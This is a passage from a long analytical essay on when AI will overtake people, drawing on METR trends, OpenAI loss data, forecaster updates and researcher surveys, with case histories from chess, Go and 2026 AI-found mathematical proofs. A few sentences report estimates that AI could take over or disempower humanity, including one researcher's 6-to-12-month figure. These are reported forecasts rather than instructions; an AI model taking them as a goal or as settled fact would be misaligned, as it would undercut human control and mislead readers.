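Four months is a short time to establish a trend, and companies presumably give their models harder work as the models improve, which could make the horizon seem to grow more slowly than it does. Still, other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

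METR has also started to test judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a line of research, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right.

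These results count more against extrapolating the trend line to 2027 than against "within decades". Even at the slow rate, the formula gives a date in the early 2030s for software tasks that take a person several years. A field ten doublings behind software would trail it by only about five and a half years if it improved at the same rate.

### The break in OpenAI's training data

METR's other important trend comes from pretraining, the much earlier stage in which a company first trains a language model to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of ten means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

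On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published losses for its models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, thinks most of what AI can do draws on the intelligence that comes from this simple training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

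This may be an acceleration of the kind Good described, but the pseudonymous commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). For about two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, where the curve bends, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ideas that people had worked out in the ordinary way, and used computing power it already had. The curve would then be steep while the company caught up and flatten afterwards.

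In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes OpenAI's data as further evidence that progress is accelerating, but he also reports doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the losses, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. GPT-4o also divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for that.

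The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, both on the flat part of the curve, have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. In those years models learned to reason through long problems, and nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining. Judged by loss alone, AI would have seemed to make almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025.

Anthropic has the same reservation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The indices that measure finished models do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use a long output to work on a problem.

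The loss data therefore make a slowdown in the near future less likely, but they don't show when machines will overtake people. Estimating that date from them would require knowing what a model can do at each level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked when he saw the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on it.

### What forecasters expect now

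The boldest current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's dates hardly changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November.

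They forecast two milestones. The first is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, which is close to what people in this debate mean by machines overtaking humans. They give this a 35 to 65 per cent chance of happening before 2028.

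They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which had spent time inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

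The chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their own model. Either the model or the observation could be wrong, and they decided that it was mostly the model. That may be right, but the observation is not very reliable either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

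One such interpretation, similar to gw's account of OpenAI, appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread still in use after METR's report. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps each company has had one speedup from the same training method, and Anthropic's came later.

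A one-off gain and a feedback loop look alike at first, but it should be possible to tell them apart within a year or so. Progress keeps accelerating in a feedback loop, rather than continuing at the new, faster rate as it does after a one-off gain.

The choice between them makes less difference to the AI Futures dates than one might expect. One of the group's methods assumes that automation adds no further speed and extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, yet it still gives a superhuman researcher by late 2027. Another extrapolates from what staff report about their own productivity and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes the feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to METR's November estimate alone, and a later date when also fitted to the slower pace of May. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests,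 because several use data from the same company and the same few months.

Others have moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as expected when it is only possible. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In October Hassabis put artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities, two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

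The researcher Ege Erdil has long expected slower progress and doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. The difference between one year and twenty matters a lot to someone planning a career, but both timelines are consistent with the claim that machines will overtake people within decades.

Such forecasters are not a random sample, because people who expect little to happen seldom write quarterly updates. Surveys of the whole field reduce that problem, though the most useful large one is already three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more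 cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, researchers' answers to the same question had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*. The even-odds date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation is only a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view. The change between the two surveys is more informative because it compares answers to the same wording. Both dates moved much earlier within one year.

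Except for the answers about occupations, all these forecasts have machines overtaking people within a few decades. The record of earlier forecasts is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of the year, but it is weak evidence that the wait will last a century, because today's forecasters have measurements of machines approaching human performance, which Simon lacked.

All of these dates also assume that nobody stops developing AI. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to suppose that science continues without disruption, and Lifland and colleagues exclude a deliberate slowdown from their forecasts, though they argue for one. Pachocki and Kaplan both discuss using loss to set limits that companies would not cross until they understood their models better. If companies adopted such limits, the forecasts could be wrong even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

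### What researchers expect for people afterwards

When machines will overtake people is a separate question from when they will displace them. Mowshowitz distinguishes several events that people conflate when they discuss timelines, including the arrival of a given ability, the point at which people are out of the loop in AI research, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. METR has a trend line for the first of these, but nothing similar exists for the point of no return, so people who date it are relying on argument.

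A few people have estimated when humans could lose control to AI. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said, in talks and an interview in November, that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks people could lose control of the future during 2027 but probably won't.

Emerj, a company that researches the AI market, interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates for *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* Of those who answered, 63 per cent expected people to have a role after the singularity, 33 per cent said it could go either way or was too uncertain to predict, and one person was sure that people would become irrelevant.

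The article is undated. It refers to "the late" physicist Stephen Hawking, so it was written after he died in March 2018. The earliest forecast it reports for the singularity is a period beginning in 2021, which suggests that the interviews took place before then. They probably predate every model discussed in this section.

The optimists imagined different roles for people. In about 22 per cent of the answers, people manage the world, either choosing what AI is for or using it like any other tool. Some of these researchers argued that machines without consciousness have no purposes of their own, so people would have to supply them. In another 30 per cent, people find a niche among other kinds of mind. They may share power with those minds, and may have handed over many decisions. Some have enhanced themselves or exist as uploaded minds.

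Robin Hanson answered that "biological humans can serve as rich capitalists" who direct from a distance how their wealth is spent. Some people would also provide the brain scans for whole brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular brains. The emulations would do most of the work. Emerj counts this as a role for humans, but it is open only to people who own something. Another respondent, Andras Kornai, expected the rich to live comfortably and the poor to be ignored.

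The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thought human minds were unlikely to play an important part, unless the AI was whimsical enough to "leave a zoo for us". He did not think enhancement would help, because a mind that could compete with AI would have to lose "all relevant traces of humanity". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, agreed that people "will not be competitive with superintelligence". He concluded that "today is our best chance to shape the future" by designing safe machines. Emerj found that 22 per cent of respondents also thought the outcome depended on human choices.

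The 63 per cent figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers expect. The percentages do not fit 32 answers, but they fit 27, with 17 people expecting a role, 9 unsure and 1 expecting irrelevance. If those 27 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share expecting a role could be anywhere from about 44 to 78 per cent. But the participants, who included the economist Hanson, were not randomly chosen. They had agreed to an interview about the singularity, and several were already known for their views on it.

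Emerj also reports that people who expected the singularity soon were more pessimistic about the human role. The evidence for this is weak, because the pattern consists of six doubtful or negative answers spread over three periods.

The wording is also a problem, because the interviewers asked about a "role", and a yes could mean governing the world, living off investments, or being one kind of mind among many. Only some of these roles are decisive. If some of the 17 optimists had Hanson's capitalists in mind and others had elected governments, the survey would still report them as agreeing. The quotations are more useful than the percentages because they give some idea of what each person meant.

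The 2023 survey by AI Impacts had a hundred times as many respondents and included a similar question, about how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that the cause was people's failure to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely. Just over two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

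Judging by those figures, most AI researchers did not expect a catastrophe, but many did not rule one out. The figures do not show how many expected people to stay in charge, because the question combined extinction with disempowerment and covered only disempowerment as bad as extinction. A researcher who was certain that machines would make every important decision, but that people would live long and pleasant lives under them, could honestly have answered zero.

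## Case histories: chess and Go after the machines won

Machines overtook the best chess players in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016, so there is already a record of what happened to people in both fields afterwards. No human now has a realistic chance against the best programs. Both games still have champions, teachers and audiences, but finding the best move, once the job of the strongest players, no longer requires a person.

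### Playing with the machine

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. In the second game of the rematch, the computer gradually built a better position and then gave Kasparov no chance to counterattack. He was so surprised that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and he stood by the charge for nearly twenty years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

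Kasparov then proposed that people and computers should play on the same side. In "advanced chess", each player consults an engine, a program that calculates and rates possible moves, but the person decides what to play. Kasparov hoped the games would combine deep human plans with flawless calculation. He drew the first such match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed players any kind of help. With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire beat a team of grandmasters 2½–1½ in the final four days later. Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen 1398, while some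 of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula, that gap means odds of more than 300 to one against the weaker player in an ordinary game. The amateurs used four engines on three computers and finished ahead of both the grandmasters and the giant Hydra machines.

Kasparov later attributed their win to skill in directing the engines towards the positions that needed a closer look. The four-game final, won by a single point, could not show that a person with a machine would always beat a machine alone, though other people cited the tournament as evidence of this. Contrary evidence began to appear within two years. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the stage before the finals, though a human entrant, the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich,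 won the event. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best team with a human in it came third. Kasparov said that year that the right operator could still help.

### The test in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives better evidence, because it has a long series of comparable results. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines throughout. Serious competitors all have access to much the same engines and databases, so to win, a player has to add something the opponent's computer will not find.

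The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the world championship finals. The last row of the table comes from the ICCF's report on the 33rd final.

| World championship final | Years | Share of games ending in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

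Even the last figure overstates how often anyone wins. In the 33rd final, 126 of the 136 games were drawn, and the other ten had a winner only because one finalist, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. The ten players who gained those wins shared the title, an outcome Tani (2025) calls "perhaps paradoxical" in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. In the next year's report, Tani (2026) adds that by 23 August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54 per cent of their games and drawn every one. With 15 players, that is about 57 games.

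The 32nd final, which ended in 2022, had 17 decisive games, but one player lost 13 of them. The other players had only four decisive games among themselves. The American Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them because of an opponent's clerical error.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how a person could still make a difference a few years earlier. In one game, the top choice of the engines at the time was a line that won a pawn but let the defender block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he could see was winning although the win was too far ahead for the engines to detect. He won another game in 2017 with a move that people and engines had both missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. Against Sergey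 Osipov in the world final, Edwards worked out a slow plan to force a pawn forward, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left.

Edwards won in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so people kept adding something to the machines' play for about two decades after losing to them. Their contribution narrowed during that time. Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th final, told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (The Washington Times, 2016).

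The draws show that the human partner's contribution hardly ever changes a result, but they do not prove that the partner now adds nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then two nearly perfect players will draw whether the human or the engine made the last improvement. Draws also become more common when humans play better without computers. The Spectator Australia notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, against fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Correspondence players have the final say on every move, much like Good's United Nations with its oracle, but they no longer have a decisive role.

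Organisers of correspondence chess are trying to give human players a meaningful role again by changing the rules. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn, and describes a trial of a new scoring system. The winner of a game gets five points and the loser none. In a draw, the player with more material left on the board gets three points and the opponent gets one, or each gets two if the material is equal. One reader replied that correspondence chess had become unnecessary, since engine tournaments do the same thing without people.

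Many players evidently disagree, since entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. Interest seems weaker at the top, where the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to start the 34th final.

### What Go players lost and learned

Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest Go players of his generation, once called Go "incomparably more subtle and intelligent" than chess. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* quotes the remark and notes that people had expected Go to resist automation for at least another century. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move, the 37th of the second game.

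A later version of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 89–11. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. Under the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 1,600 to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor.

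Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason, but his explanation deserves to be taken at face value. Being the best player was part of what made the work worth doing for him, and barring machines from human tournaments could not restore that.

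Many other professionals used the machines to improve. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by using a superhuman program to estimate how close the player's chance of winning was to the chance after the program's own choice of move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more likely to be good.

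Other studies help to show that the programs caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong free program came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players gaining more. An earlier study by Shin's group compared professionals who had access to such a program with players in the Korean army who did not, and only the players with access improved significantly. This comparison is much better evidence than a rising trend alone, which could have come from better coaching or stronger competition.

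It is less clear how much the players understand. A program grades the moves in these studies, so a player who memorises a program's openings will get a better grade even without understanding them. Since 2017, people have chosen the same moves as the programs much more often, as one would expect if they were copying. The finding about new moves does not rule out copying, because a move that no human had played before may have come from a program. But players have always learned partly by copying stronger players, and a player who copies a move still has to follow it with a good one.

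### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, let researchers study understanding more directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas missing from human chess, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists, which they wrote as a vector *v*. To find one, they took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred, along with a worse sequence that it had considered, and solved this problem:

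minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

*z*ₜ⁺ is the network's list of numbers at step *t* of the preferred sequence, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list at the same step of the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred sequence as in the worse one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, keeps the concept simple by setting most of them to zero.

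Most of the vectors found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports that choosing a version that had not already learned the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also required a concept to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

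In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the attack and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions like this one, then studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. Because the experiment only compared four players before and after the lesson, practice might explain part of the gain. The filtering also favoured ideas that are easy to pass on, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But the best human players could learn some of it, even though nobody had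 thought of it in centuries of chess.

### Who still plays, and who keeps the machines out

Chess has become more popular since the machines won. The largest chess website, Chess.com, has reported more than 200 million registered accounts, though many must be inactive or duplicates. In 2025 more than 143,000 people on the site voted on moves in a single game against Carlsen and held him to a draw. In an NPR report on that game (Wise 2025), a chess expert credits the boom to the pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Neither cause has much to do with engines, but engines evidently did not put the newcomers off.

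People who are clearly not the best in the world also keep competing. The 2025 World Senior Championships drew a record 467 players from 67 countries, according to ChessBase's *World Seniors*. Lee's defeat brought Go to a wider public, and programs have become standard tools for studying and reviewing games.

Slow online chess allows a comparison of play with and without engines. Chess.com runs a championship that gives players a day for each move and bans engines. It had about 7,000 entrants in 2018, and by 2023 demand was so high that the site limited the field to 35,000. The ICCF offers slow chess with engines. In an ICCF report on the federation's future, one of its officials described its market as "no more than a few thousand worldwide". The comparison is imperfect because Chess.com is a large business and the ICCF is a small non-commercial body with an old-fashioned website, but it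 fits the idea that most players want to test themselves against another person.

Contests between unaided humans need protection from computer help. Chess organisations ban electronic devices from the playing hall, and Chess.com uses computers to check the games of the winners of its slow championship. The rules are hard to enforce because a phone can run an engine that beats any grandmaster. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted to using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. The ICCF permits engines partly because nobody can see what a correspondence player does at home.

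Audiences have also kept watching humans play, mistakes included. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reports that Carlsen won its first official world championship with shuffled starting positions by beating Fabiano Caruana in the decisive game "from a dead lost position". Against the best engines, he would have lost from there. Tournament organisers still pay people to play in front of a crowd. GamesBeat's *Unbeatable Magnus Carlsen takes chess prize at Esports World Cup* reports that Carlsen also won the chess event at the 2026 Esports World Cup.

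People lost their authority over the game itself. Champions used to be the final judges of which move was best, and now any spectator with a phone can correct them. Edwards used a modern engine to check the old games he was proudest of and found serious errors in almost all of them. Competition, teaching and audiences survived because they depend on people wanting to play, improve and watch others play, and none of that requires a human to find the best move.

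### How far the lesson carries

Games make the human position look stronger than it is elsewhere, because organisers can exclude machines with almost no harm. A grandmaster who overlooks a checkmate loses a game, but if a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the patient may die. A hospital that banned a better machine to keep diagnosis human would soon lose its patients, since people who want a correct diagnosis, a sound bridge or a cheap delivery usually care more about the result than about who produced it.

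Edwards calls his own branch of chess a canary in the coal mine for accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers, all of whom he expects to come under pressure within a decade. The analogy fits work in which only the result counts and everyone may use the same tools. In such work, people who direct machines could remain useful for years after the machines surpass them, and then stop making a difference even though no one has dismissed them. This took twenty years in chess, but that is a poor guide to how long it would take elsewhere, and teams of people and AI have had mixed results in other tasks.

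Chess is also a limited guide to whether humans would keep a role in deciding, because its rules fix the aim. The human partner could contribute only better ways of winning, and had nothing to add once the engine could find those itself. A town council planning a bridge also has to choose what it wants, and chess cannot show whether a machine should make that choice. The survival of human chess is better evidence about activities that people value for their own sake, which would matter a great deal if nobody needed to work.

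## Observations from 2026: the work left to mathematicians and AI researchers

Researchers have to choose a problem before solving it, then interpret and use the answer, which chess players don't have to do. Research might therefore leave people more to do than chess did once machines are better at solving the problems. This became possible to check in 2026, when AI proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades and wrote most of the code at one of the companies that develop it. Many of the people affected have described what they do now.

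### Three proofs and the people around them

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how often prime numbers occur. Around a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 ÷ ln *x* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives about 78,627, and the true count of primes in that range is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

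On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI had also drafted a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to 250,000 pages that Alpöge considered "slop", and he posted a four-page summary instead (Cutts 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*). According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. McBurnett also quotes Alpöge as admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

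People did at least choose the problem. According to Anthropic, a member of its staff had earlier told Claude to make a serious attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that every point in a certain infinite set lies on a single line. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of points on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately. Suppose a teacher wants to split a school into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A standard method always separates at least about 88 per cent as many pairs as the best possible split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it.

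The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper presenting the proof so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof was meant to do, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She called the central construction, which was new to her, "alien craziness". As far as Aaronson could tell, no human had yet understood more than a few of the 372 results, if any.

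The third proof was better prepared for its readers. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as cables connecting a group of villages. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either relied on randomness or fell just short of that speed. In their account, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with hardly any intellectual help from people. The three researchers then verified the proof carefully before simplifying and clarifying it.

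Moshkovitz had to start from a text that no person had worked through, while Khanna, Putterman and Song, all experts, had already done that work for their readers. The three didn't need to come up with the main idea, but they did need to know enough to recognise that it worked and to see what they could leave out.

### What mathematicians now say their job is

The mathematician Terence Tao had described this kind of work in a summer lecture. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the field's textbooks, usually with a better proof than the first one. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable.

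Mathematicians have given most of the credit to those who complete the first stage, finding a proof. That did little harm while proofs were scarce, because anyone who found a hard proof usually also developed techniques and trained students. Tao expects proofs to become abundant and create a backlog at every later stage.

The Riemann proof is the most extreme case so far. It was verified in a day but still has no readable explanation. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

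Tao gives several reasons for thinking that people will keep the later stages. He complains that current models write at length about trivial steps and rush through the new ideas, but he expects them to improve. He also worries that their prose could become too smooth. Where a human author struggled, the paper usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader learns where to slow down. Losing these signs would matter, but a model could presumably learn to mark the hard places too. His strongest reason is that digestion consists of other mathematicians changing how they think and work, which no author can do for them, with or without AI.

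Other sciences could develop a similar backlog if AI proposes hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Experiments would then be the bottleneck because, as Kelly pointed out, they take time no matter how much thinking is done.

Mathematicians' habits have changed quickly. *From Solvers to Research*, published in July 2026, collects the views of prominent mathematicians but does not claim that these views are typical. Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription. By summer 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, was using it to speed up routine work and checking the output independently. Martin Hairer advises colleagues to look for flaws in AI-generated arguments as an opponent would, trace their sources, rewrite them in their own words, and disclose any AI help that affected the mathematics.

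Some papers now disclose help from AI. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes a short statement that the ideas behind two of its theorems came out of discussions with Astra, and that the authors checked everything, including the references. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) also acknowledges AI help and is accompanied by Lean files, so readers can check the results by computer instead of relying on the authors' care.

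De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody understands the argument it produced. But the definition has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now rely on it in other work. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. Their objection is more convincing as a description of what mathematicians still want, which is close to what Tao wants.

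Cutts compares the traditional mathematician to an astronomer who also had to be the telescope. If AI becomes the telescope, there is still astronomy to do, but many people went into mathematics because they liked being the telescope. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen describes "a complicated mix of feelings" after OpenAI's AI solved a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports grief and anger, and a warning that there might be no mathematics in 50 years if the field does not adapt. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that in October, three computer scientists rushed out a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of a coming AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

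Lee Sedol gave a similar reason for leaving Go. Aaronson thinks everyone who cared about solving precisely stated problems is now in the same position. Moshkovitz, who had more reason than most to be bitter, could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, since AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

### Records that rest on a human idea

In one well-known search, a human idea is still doing much of the work. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

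*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*

and mathematicians want to know which fractions *x* and *y* solve it. Some curves have infinitely many such solutions, all of which can be generated from a few starting points. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28, and it took until 2024 for Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun to find one of rank at least 29.

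In August Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, found with the help of AI. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to break a record mathematicians had spent years on. By November people using AI had searched about 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

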